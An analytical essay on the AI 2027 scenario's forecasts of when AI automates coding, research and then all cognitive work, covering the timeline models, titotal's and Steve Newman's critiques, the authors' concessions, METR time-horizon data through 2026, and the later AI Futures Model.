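The forecasters assumed that AI would help to close these gaps, so they expected a shorter wait than the sums imply. They disagreed most about work without ready-made tests. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times, and FutureSearch doubted that agents would soon manage without such feedback. Lifland thought that an AI able to complete month-long projects would probably have learned to handle vague ones too. But he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its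 effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

The time-horizon-extension model gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median forecast of 2027 for the superhuman coder. The benchmarks-and-gaps model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The forecasters then allowed for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, which moved their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. Their uncertainty was much wider than these differences, with Lifland's 80% interval running from 2026 to beyond 2050.

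Both methods estimate only when the superhuman coder would arrive, not when AI would master research taste, office work or anything else. The order of the milestones is therefore an assumption of the forecast, not a result.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the forecast's code. The resulting essay, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, argues that the forecast's basic structure has little support, whatever numbers are used.

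One of titotal's objections was to the curve with shrinking doubling times. A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date needs a strong justification, and titotal found the one in AI 2027 weak. AI 2027 suggested that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones, because a year-long project requires few skills that a week-long one doesn't. titotal doubted this because an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year's job takes someone with years of experience, and there are fewer examples of year-long work for an AI to learn from. AI 2027 also fixed the shrinkage at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

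The curve also fitted the past badly once the model's other adjustments were included. METR's graph had only 11 data points, too few to settle which curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six such extrapolations of the same data, the date for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

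The model's forecast barely changed with the initial horizon. When a Reddit user changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

titotal's fourth objection concerned the way AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The same speed-ups also meant that even the supposedly constant doubling time shrank as the simulation went on.

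titotal found that the code for the benchmarks and gaps model never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Instead, each forecaster entered a personal estimate of when AI would reach the target score. Lifland's 80% interval for that date ended in 2031, long after the fitted curve reached that score.

### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project published a long reply in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Its main concession was a bug in how the model calculated interim speed-ups. Lifland had estimated that AI was making algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The code set the halfway speed to the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. He had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add back the original 1, which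 gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Correcting this made the median date of the superhuman coder about nine months later.

Other corrections had a larger combined effect. Many came from another critic, Peter Johnson, and the most important was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon-extension method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

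It also conceded that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted time horizons was a simplified illustration that didn't come from the model, and that its code had a bug. On RE-Bench, it agreed that the write-up should have made the forecasters' personal adjustments clearer.

The authors now thought they should have given shrinking doubling times more weight than 45%. Their main argument was that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any constant doubling time allows. They added that long projects depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning, breaking up a task and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once.

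The argument from infinite horizons is sound, but the horizon could still double at a steady pace until well after the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin at tasks of weeks to months. When he compared the difficulty of various jumps, he got a shrinkage of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, but 30% between weeks and years. He concluded that the 10% curve was too aggressive for short tasks compared with long ones, but kept the formula because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

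The reply to the nanosecond test is more convincing. If acceleration depends on how capable AI already is, a much less capable AI should have a longer doubling time as well as a shorter horizon. The Reddit user changed only the horizon. Changing both moves the whole curve to a later date, as one would expect.

The date still depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, the length of the first doubling and the rate at which later doublings shrink. The formula reaches an infinite horizon in 25 months if the first doubling takes 2.5 months, and in 90 months if it takes 9. Both first-doubling values are within the forecasters' 80% range. Keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months but changing the shrinkage from 10% to 8% adds 11 months.

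After the bug fix, the accelerating curve fitted past time horizons much better. The forecasters admitted that this was partly luck, because they hadn't tested the curve against that data before publication.

### Which objections affect the order

Nearly all of titotal's objections concern when the superhuman coder arrives. It arrives later if the doubling time never shrinks, or if AI speeds up research less than Lifland assumed. Coding would probably still come before research taste, because code is easier to check than the value of an experiment.

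A later date could still affect the order indirectly. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, other skills have little time to catch up. If it arrives in 2033, FutureSearch's median forecast, companies will have had six more years to train AI for office work and for choosing experiments, so the reasons for putting coding first would have to hold for much longer.

titotal also raises the possibility that time horizons miss something essential about a good AI researcher, so that an AI could score extremely well and still not be a superhuman coder. The gap that worried FutureSearch most is a plausible candidate. A programmer with only a vague brief has to work out what colleagues want, weigh their competing aims and judge without a score whether the work is any good. These abilities are close to research taste and to ordinary office work. If they turn out to be the last obstacle to automating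 coding, AI may acquire them for all three at about the same time, and the superhuman coder would have only a short lead or none.

METR's data give some support to this concern. Jurkovic compared AI's performance on METR's messier tasks, which lack clear feedback, with its performance on tidier ones. Performance on the messier tasks lagged by about seven months for tasks of more than an hour and by about 15 months for shorter ones. A lag of that size would delay the superhuman coder, but it would still arrive before the superhuman researcher. But even METR's messy tasks are tidier than a job at an AI company, so the true lag could be longer.

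### The trend in 2026

METR has since revised its tasks and measured much longer horizons. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

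METR considers horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Once an AI completes most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100. Its tests can therefore no longer show whether the doubling time is shrinking, at the stage when this matters most for the forecast.

Up to that limit, progress was at least as fast as Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed. The 50% time horizon doubled four times, from one hour to 16, in about 13 months, between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and METR's evaluation of Mythos Preview in March 2026. Four doublings would have taken 18 months at a constant 4.5 months each, or about 15.5 months if each took 10% less time than the one before. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast uses the 80% horizon.

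The scenario's date of March 2027 still requires much longer time horizons. In METR's original report, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 16 hours means an 80% horizon of about three hours. Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months of work is then about six doublings away, and Lifland's requirement of 10 years is about 13 away. March 2027 is a year after the Mythos evaluation, so the horizon would have to double every two months to meet Jurkovic's requirement by then, and every month to meet Lifland's.

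The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimates that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. If that pace continued, AI would meet Jurkovic's requirement in mid-2028 and Lifland's in the second half of 2030. If the pace increased, both dates would be earlier.

Lifland and his colleagues had already become less confident in the scenario's pace when METR published these figures. In their December 2025 reply to titotal, they still called 2027 plausible, but less likely than they had thought in April. Lifland had originally set his own median later than his models' because he expected the factors the models left out to cause more delays than speed-ups. By December, he and his colleagues judged that this adjustment had been right so far.

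## AI 2027: from coder to researcher to superintelligence

In the story, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that pace in a separate takeoff forecast, where they assume the coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate how long each later step would take. Their median for the whole period is about a year.

The date when coding is automated still matters indirectly, because a later date would suggest a slower takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that he considers the wait for automated coding and the length of the takeoff closely correlated. If coding needs more compute and better algorithms than he expected, the later steps probably will too.

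### The full definitions

Kokotajlo and Lifland define each milestone by comparison with people who already do the work:

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 agents for every human researcher, on 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Meet the same standard for the whole job of the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments |
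| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median and best researchers, with the same speed and number of agents |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the median and best professionals in the field |

To meet the speed requirement, a superhuman coder must finish in one hour a job that takes the top coder 30, not counting the time either spends waiting for experiments. Some of the savings can come from making fewer mistakes, so it doesn't have to think 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would have to be able to run 30,000 such agents, which together must cover the specialities of all its top coders.

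The 5% limit is roughly the share of compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a leading company to spend on automated research by then. An AI that matched the best coder but needed all of the company's compute would not qualify.

The "gap" in the definitions of SIAR and ASI is a ratio, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth four times as much as the median researcher's, a superintelligent AI researcher's work must be worth 4 × 4 = 16 times as much as the best human's. The definition of superintelligence takes the median from a whole profession instead of one elite company. That median professional is weaker, so the gap is wider and the standard is higher.

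### What is true by definition

Part of the published order would hold whenever AI reaches all four milestones. Coding is part of AI research, so an AI that does the whole research job better than anyone can also do the coding. The superhuman coder therefore can't arrive after the superhuman researcher, though they could arrive together. AI research is also one of the cognitive tasks that superintelligence covers, so superintelligence can't arrive before the superhuman researcher.

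This is true even if AI learns the underlying skills in the opposite order. If AI mastered research taste in 2028 and coding only in 2030, it would become a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher at the same time, and the milestones would still be in the published order. None of the milestones describes an AI with superb taste that writes mediocre code. The order of the two milestones therefore wouldn't be evidence that coding is easier than taste, though a long gap between them would be.

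The length of each gap is a forecast, as is the claim that AI becomes superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI's other abilities to improve during the same period, with varying delays. But the four definitions are also consistent with an AI that could handle accounting, legal work and office administration years before it could write research code.

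### How a century of research fits into a year

To estimate a gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland start by imagining a company that has just built a superhuman coder but may not use AI to speed up its research. The company has a fixed number of researchers and chips, and can't use more computing power to train a new model than it used for the superhuman coder. The gap in human-only years is the time its researchers would need to reach the next milestone.

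Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate the AI research uplift at each milestone. Their simulation raises the uplift gradually from one milestone to the next and calculates how much calendar time the work would take. The fourth column below comes from a simplified calculation that is not part of their forecast:

| Step | Human-only years (median and 80% interval) | Uplift, start to end | Simplified calculation, in years | Published median, in years |
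|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.40, or 0.34 with the 15% chance of no gap | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the simplified calculation, *H* is the number of human-only years, and the uplift grows exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work proceeds. Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the uplift at that point. Adding up all the pieces gives a calendar time of

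(*H*/*a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

For the step from coder to researcher, this is (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years. The same work would take 0.8 years if the uplift stayed at 5, and 0.16 years if it were 25 from the start. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about 0.34 years.

The three steps then add up to about 0.8 years, which would put superintelligence in December 2027, the date in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is later, in April 2028, because each step has a small chance of taking very long. This makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the steps' medians.

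The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The simulation treats the uplifts as exact numbers, so allowing for uncertainty about them would widen the interval further. It also leaves out any growth in compute, which would make takeoff faster.

In the simplified calculation, lowering the uplifts from 5 and 25 to 2 and 10 lengthens the step from coder to researcher from 0.40 to about 1.0 year. Dividing all four uplifts by 2.5, as this does for the first two, would lengthen the whole takeoff from about 0.8 to 2 years. The AI Futures Project has put the superhuman coder's uplift at 4 in the story, 5 in the takeoff forecast, and 8.5 in Lifland's original estimate for the timelines model. With an uplift of 25 at the next milestone, these values give between 0.29 and 0.46 years for the step from coder to researcher.

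The group acknowledges that this part of the scenario is uncertain. Its tabletop exercise, in which participants act out the development of advanced AI, starts in April 2027 of the scenario, just after the superhuman coder arrives. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that this is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", partly because major governments would consider extreme measures from then on. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

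### From coder to researcher

The estimate for the first gap combines four possibilities:

| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Human-only years (median and 80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Missing skills that take no more compute to train than coding did | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Missing skills that would take more compute to train | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |
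| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |

The first argument for no gap is that people have a poor record of guessing which skills will be hard for machines. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI can be bad at things people find easy, such as walking, and good at things people find hard, such as chess. Great engineers and great scientists may also share general habits, such as planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. An AI with those habits might then need little further training.

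If the coder does lack some skills, the company would probably have to build new training exercises. In these, an AI might manage a team of superhuman coders, try to improve on the best published result, or predict the outcome of an experiment before it runs. Another exercise would ask an AI whose training data ended six months ago to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. The 25% and 30% cases differ in how much compute the exercises need. Exercises in which large teams of agents spend the equivalent of years on big projects could need far more compute than coding exercises, in which case the company would have to wait for better algorithms to reduce the amount needed.

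Research exercises are hard to score correctly, but Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the same is true of some coding tasks. For example, no simple test shows whether a program is secure, tidy and does what the scientist wanted. A company with a superhuman coder must have found some way to train for such tasks, and the same method might work for research.

If it doesn't, the gap is a scientific problem. Research might require learning from very few examples, which current training methods do badly and engineers may not need. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that solving this would take years but not decades, because game-playing AI researchers overcame several similar barriers in about a decade. They also argue that most obstacles that could keep AI from superhuman research in 2027 would have prevented superhuman coding too. This argument applies only if the coder arrives that early.

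These probabilities aren't based on data, and Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were the weakest part of the method because it's hard to know how to ask anyone about them. FutureSearch's forecasters expected a longer first step, with a median of 0.55 calendar years compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. The top of FutureSearch's range was 2.1 years.

### Beyond the best human researcher

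Nobody has seen research by anything more capable than the best human researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from progress within the human range. They assume that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies the value of an AI's research by a fixed factor, though other forecasters dispute the size of that factor. They also assume that when AI matches the median researcher at OpenBrain, the field will have done the equivalent of 10 years of research at its 2025 pace. Another five years of research by humans alone would bring AI level with the best researcher.

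Those five years increase the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. By definition, the gap between SAR and SIAR is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. That takes it from 15 to about 34, and the difference is the 19 human-only years.

The size of the next gap depends heavily on the five-year guess. If AI needs one year to go from median to best, the next gap is 2.3 years. If it needs 10 years, the gap is 60 years, and if it needs 25, the gap is almost 400. All three values lie within Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval.

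FutureSearch's forecasters expected this gap to need less work than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with a median of 11.5 human-only years, but thought it would take one calendar year instead of 0.3. They must have assumed a much lower uplift. Dividing the first median by the second gives a crude estimate of their average uplift, about 12, compared with about 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

### Where the uplifts come from

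Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. Research would speed up much less because experiments would still take time to run. They estimated how a company could use all that coding labour to get more out of its chips:

- **Concentrating on the best project** would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Today, giving one team all the chips would leave them idle while the team wrote code.
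- **Running smaller experiments** would add a factor of 1.2 to 2.
- **Wasting less compute**, for example by catching bugs early, would add another factor of 1.2 to 2.
- **Designing richer experiments** that test several things at once would add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5.
- **Shared blind spots** would reduce the total by up to 20%, because all the agents would be copies of the same AI.

Multiplying these estimates gives about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5. When they extended the method to the superhuman researcher, they got 417 and rejected it because it felt too high. They acknowledge that this casts some doubt on the 5 as well. One possible explanation is that the factors overlap, so multiplying them counts the same saving more than once.

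For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland used surveys. One estimate assumes that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast, which leaves researchers with a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already guessed, from their poll of six safety researchers, that a tenth of the compute would cut research speed to 40%. They extended this to a thirtieth and got 22%, for a net speed-up of about 7. Their formula gives 26%, for a speed-up of nearly 8, but that error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 40%.

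The answers in the poll ranged from 20% of normal speed to no slowdown. Using the poll's median of 60% instead of 40% would give a speed-up of about 14, while using 20% would give about 3. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about whether to raise the 7 because AIs don't need sleep. Lifland would have used 10, but Kokotajlo was reluctant to extrapolate any further from the poll.

The remaining adjustments extend the estimate from these faster employees to superhuman researchers. Employing 30 times as many multiplies progress by about 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. The AIs' lack of diversity cuts the total roughly in half. The result is an uplift of 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

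The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends of the forecasters, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Real companies already employ some of the best researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland used the square root, 2.5.

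The other estimate uses Forethought's interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much mental work. The company would also have enough extra compute to run the copies. The answers ranged from AI progress 1.5 times as fast to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the mean because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiplied by the same 2.5 to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher, which gave 24.

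They were surprised that the two estimates came out so close, and settled on 25. But both estimates contain the same 2.5 from the same eight people, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviewed researchers were also inconsistent. When interviewers asked them about each source of speed-up separately, their answers multiplied to an average of 14 instead of 5. Using 14 would raise the uplift from about 25 to 70.

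The uplifts of 250 and 2,000 depend even more on the survey of eight. The median answer was that, because of research taste alone, a company of its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones. SIAR is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250. For superintelligence, they multiplied that by 8 to get 2,000.

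This assumes that gains in taste remain just as useful far beyond the level of the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that differences between researchers don't seem to shrink near the top, and that AI companies pay their best researchers very high salaries. It would also be a coincidence if the best people alive had almost reached the limit. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement above human level, but they don't show that the next two gaps are worth a factor of 10.

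### The Amdahl's law objection

Uplifts this large are possible only if almost all of the work speeds up. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, a process can become at most 1/*f* times as fast if a share *f* of the original work stays at its old pace. An uplift of 25 therefore requires *f* to be at most 4%, an uplift of 250 at most 0.4%, and an uplift of 2,000 at most 0.05%, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

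Steve Newman, who reviewed a draft of the scenario, centred his critique, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), on this point. He noted that besides choosing, coding and interpreting experiments, companies building better models must collect and clean data, design tests, manage large training runs and check for safety problems. Models for medicine or law may need their own methods and experts. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest, so Newman thought uplifts in the hundreds or thousands amounted to "pricing to perfection".

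Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments, and AI can't speed that up. Amdahl's law seems to limit the overall speedup to a factor of two, but that limit applies to how quickly a company can do its current tasks. If AI has better taste and chooses different experiments that each teach the company five times as much, progress is at least five times as fast with the same number of experiments.

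This reply works for experiments, but Newman answered that progress isn't simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives no real help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed, and AI can't speed up research more than 100-fold. Better research taste makes up for some of that, but it doesn't speed up tasks such as cleaning a dataset. Newman also expected AI to develop taste well after coding skill, too late to make up for its weaknesses in the early stages.

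Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had overlooked the definitions. A superhuman researcher works 30 times as fast as people, so even if it is only as good as they are at those ten activities, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. An AI that was useless at any essential activity would not be a superhuman researcher. Greenblatt therefore thought that a limit on the uplift would have to come from something outside the AI's control, such as a shortage of compute.

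Newman accepted this and, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI reached each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, but Kokotajlo and Lifland used the term to cover all the work that researchers and engineers do to improve AI. Newman thought that the milestones themselves might take longer to reach under this broader definition.

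He had therefore shifted from doubting the uplifts to doubting the human-only years. In the simplified calculation, calendar time grows in proportion to the human-only years, so if the first gap takes 16 of them instead of 4, it lasts about 1.6 calendar years. Greenblatt himself thought the uplifts in AI 2027 were too high and the human-only years somewhat too long. Together, these views made him expect a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

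Newman's objection also still applies in full to the superhuman coder. That milestone is defined only by engineering ability, so people would still choose the experiments at their own pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to allow for this by reducing a 100-fold speed-up in coding to an uplift of 5, but the reduction is a guess.

Lifland disagreed with Newman about how long people would keep that role. Coding projects that take several months have few intermediate results that a machine can check, so Lifland thought an AI able to handle them would already have learned to work without clear feedback. He therefore expected AI to automate coding "not that much before other fuzzier skills", which supports a short gap between coder and researcher. As Newman pointed out, Lifland's view also implies that the superhuman coder would be close to a general intelligence, and a company would have to build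 it without a superhuman coder's help.

### Whether the other skills follow

The last step, from SIAR to superintelligence, is the only one that takes AI beyond research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate its size relative to the gap between SAR and SIAR. They guess that spreading research-level skill to every other cognitive task would take about half as much progress as that gap, and that meeting the higher standard of whole professions would take a bit less than one more gap. They raised the total from 1.25 gaps to 1.5 to allow for diminishing returns, and the simulation converted this into a median of 95 human-only years.

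Part of AI 2027's argument is a guess that skill at research carries over to almost everything else. Newman found this part hard to follow, and another reader thought it needed much more support. In a comment quoted in Newman's follow-up, Lifland gave two reasons for the guess, then conceded that he and Kokotajlo hadn't justified it thoroughly because they "didn't get around to it".

His first reason was that superhuman research requires AI to pursue goals over long periods in very different situations, and an AI that can do this should also manage other long projects. The second was that once AI learns from fewer examples than people need, it can quickly pick up the knowledge for a new field. This is plausible for work that depends mostly on reasoning and reading, but less convincing for skills that people learn from slow feedback, such as running a business. A company can't know whether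 an AI's strategy was good until someone has tried it.

With uplifts this high, the guess could be badly wrong without changing the calendar time much. With the forecasters' median inputs, the simplified calculation gives about 80 human-only years for the last step, or less than two months of calendar time. If spreading the skill took four times as much progress as they assume, the step would need about 350 human-only years but still take only seven months. If it took ten times as much, the step would need more than 4,000 human-only years and take about seven calendar years.

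These figures assume that AI research uplift speeds up every skill equally. Suppose an AI needs two years of experience with real customers and real failures to become superhuman at running companies. A 2,000-fold research uplift can reduce the experience the AI needs, but it can't make customers decide faster. Because superintelligence by definition covers every cognitive task, it would not arrive until AI had mastered the skill that takes longest to learn.

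Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision, because building better AI draws on so many skills. In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he wrote that he expected such a researcher to arrive at about the same time as an AI that could do any remote job that doesn't require sight. Most office skills would then arrive with research skill, not after it as in the published order. Outsiders would still see much the same sequence, because companies take time to put a new AI to work.

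## The AI Futures Model: the same order with longer gaps

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's separate timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. As in the scenario, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself until it surpasses people at everything. But the dates are later and the gaps are longer. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the older model.

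Each forecaster runs the model with his own estimates, then adjusts the result for whatever he thinks the model leaves out. Some estimates come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

### The new milestones

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, using 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as a research staff who were all as good as the company's best researcher |
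| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the median professional and the best |

The automated coder (AC) replaced the superhuman coder as the main coding milestone. AC is reached when a company no longer needs human coders, and its efficiency requirement is weaker. An AI that could do all of a company's coding, but only at the pace of the present staff, would automate coding in the ordinary sense. It would still fall far short of a superhuman coder, which must also meet AI 2027's 30-fold requirements for speed and number of copies. The AI's speed can keep rising after AC.

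The AI Futures Project also dropped the 30-fold requirements for the superhuman researcher, so the gap between coder and researcher in the new model doesn't measure quite the same thing as the gap in AI 2027. A superhuman researcher must still qualify as an automated coder, so it can't arrive before the automated coder does.

### Automating coding

The model starts with METR's trend in time horizons and a guess about the horizon an automated coder would need. It then ties the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. The automated coder therefore arrives later if companies buy chips or hire researchers more slowly than before, and sooner if AI speeds up research.

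The forecasters also let the horizon grow faster than exponentially because, as they had told titotal, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. This choice still matters. When Kokotajlo switched to a constant doubling time and left his other inputs alone, his forecast for the automated coder became five years later, 2034. A constant doubling time of about four months, the faster pace seen since 2024, gave 2030.

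METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's reliance on a setting that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing this setting could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR doubts that anyone can determine the right value, because time horizons are too vaguely defined, and suggests estimating how much AI speeds up work instead.

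### Automating research taste

In the AI Futures Model, the amount of research a company does is the number of experiments it can run multiplied by its research taste. Better coding raises the number of experiments, but with diminishing returns, because the company has a limited number of chips to run them on.

The company uses AI's judgment instead of a researcher's wherever AI's is better. At first, only the weakest researchers have worse taste than AI, so the company's average taste improves slowly. Once AI surpasses most of the staff, every further improvement in its taste benefits nearly all of the company's research.

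The time from AC to SAR depends on three estimates: how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model projects that coding will be about ten times as fast by May 2030, when AI will have the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company. Kokotajlo checked whether this was sensible and thought it sounded about right.

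Coding is therefore ahead in the model, but taste is not far behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo also assume that the two are correlated, so in simulations where coding improves unusually fast, taste tends to as well. This makes it unlikely that AI automates coding very early and then takes decades to learn to choose experiments.

### When better taste is enough to accelerate progress

Once AI has automated all of AI research, it can use its taste to improve its own software, and the improved software has better taste. Whether progress then accelerates depends on two numbers:

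- *m* measures the benefit of better software. If software becomes ten times as efficient, AI's taste improves enough to make research 10*ᵐ* times as fast.
- *β* measures the cost. To make software ten times as efficient, the total research done so far has to grow by a factor of 10*ᵝ*.

Research here means experiments weighted by taste, so an experiment chosen twice as well counts double. The calculation holds the number of chips and coding quality fixed and ignores any ultimate limit on intelligence.

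Let *S* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the total research done so far. The speed of research is proportional to *Sᵐ*, and *R* is proportional to *Sᵝ*. Expressing *S* in terms of *R* gives

speed of research = *k* × *R*^(*m*/*β*),

where *k* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *R* gives the percentage growth rate of the total, *k* × *R*^(*m*/*β* − 1). If *m* is larger than *β*, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as research accumulates. If the two are equal, research grows at a steady exponential rate. If *m* is smaller, research still gets faster, but each doubling of its speed takes longer than the one before.

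The values of *β* and *m* also determine how much longer each doubling of research speed takes than the last. For the speed to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(*β*/*m*), so each doubling needs 2^(*β*/*m*) times as much research as the one before. The company does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(*β*/*m*) / 2 times as long.

With Lifland's median inputs, *m* is 0.248 and *β* is 0.315. The table compares this with a case in which *β* is the same but *m* is twice as large as *β*, and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months in both:

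| | Lifland's median inputs | A faster case |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | 0.248 | 0.63 |
| *β* | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Effect on research speed of a tenfold gain in efficiency | 1.8 times as fast | 4.3 times as fast |
| Growth in total research needed for that gain | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | About 20% longer | About 30% shorter |
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 14.5, 17.5, 21 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
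| Time until research is 16 times as fast | 65 months | 31 months |

In the faster case, the formula gives infinite speed after 41 months. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but the software might improve enormously first.

The AI Futures Project calls this kind of acceleration a taste-only singularity. To estimate how likely it is, the group runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from Lifland's ranges. In 38% of these simulations, *m* exceeds *β* and the doublings get shorter. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in the 2025 takeoff forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The doublings in the table's faster case shorten at close to that rate.

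Most of the difference from 2025 comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the median simulation, improvements in taste alone no longer sustain an intelligence explosion. But in practice a company would also keep buying chips and improving its AI coders. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the superhuman researcher, while in others the acceleration fades and reaching superintelligence requires more compute.

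### From research skill to general skill

The model simulates AI research in some detail, but not law, accounting or management. To estimate when TED-AI will arrive, a forecaster judges how far an AI's research taste would have to exceed the superhuman researcher's before the AI could match top experts at everything else. The forecaster measures this distance in multiples of the gap in taste between a median researcher and the best one. If the estimate is one gap, for example, the model predicts TED-AI when AI's taste is one gap above the best human's.

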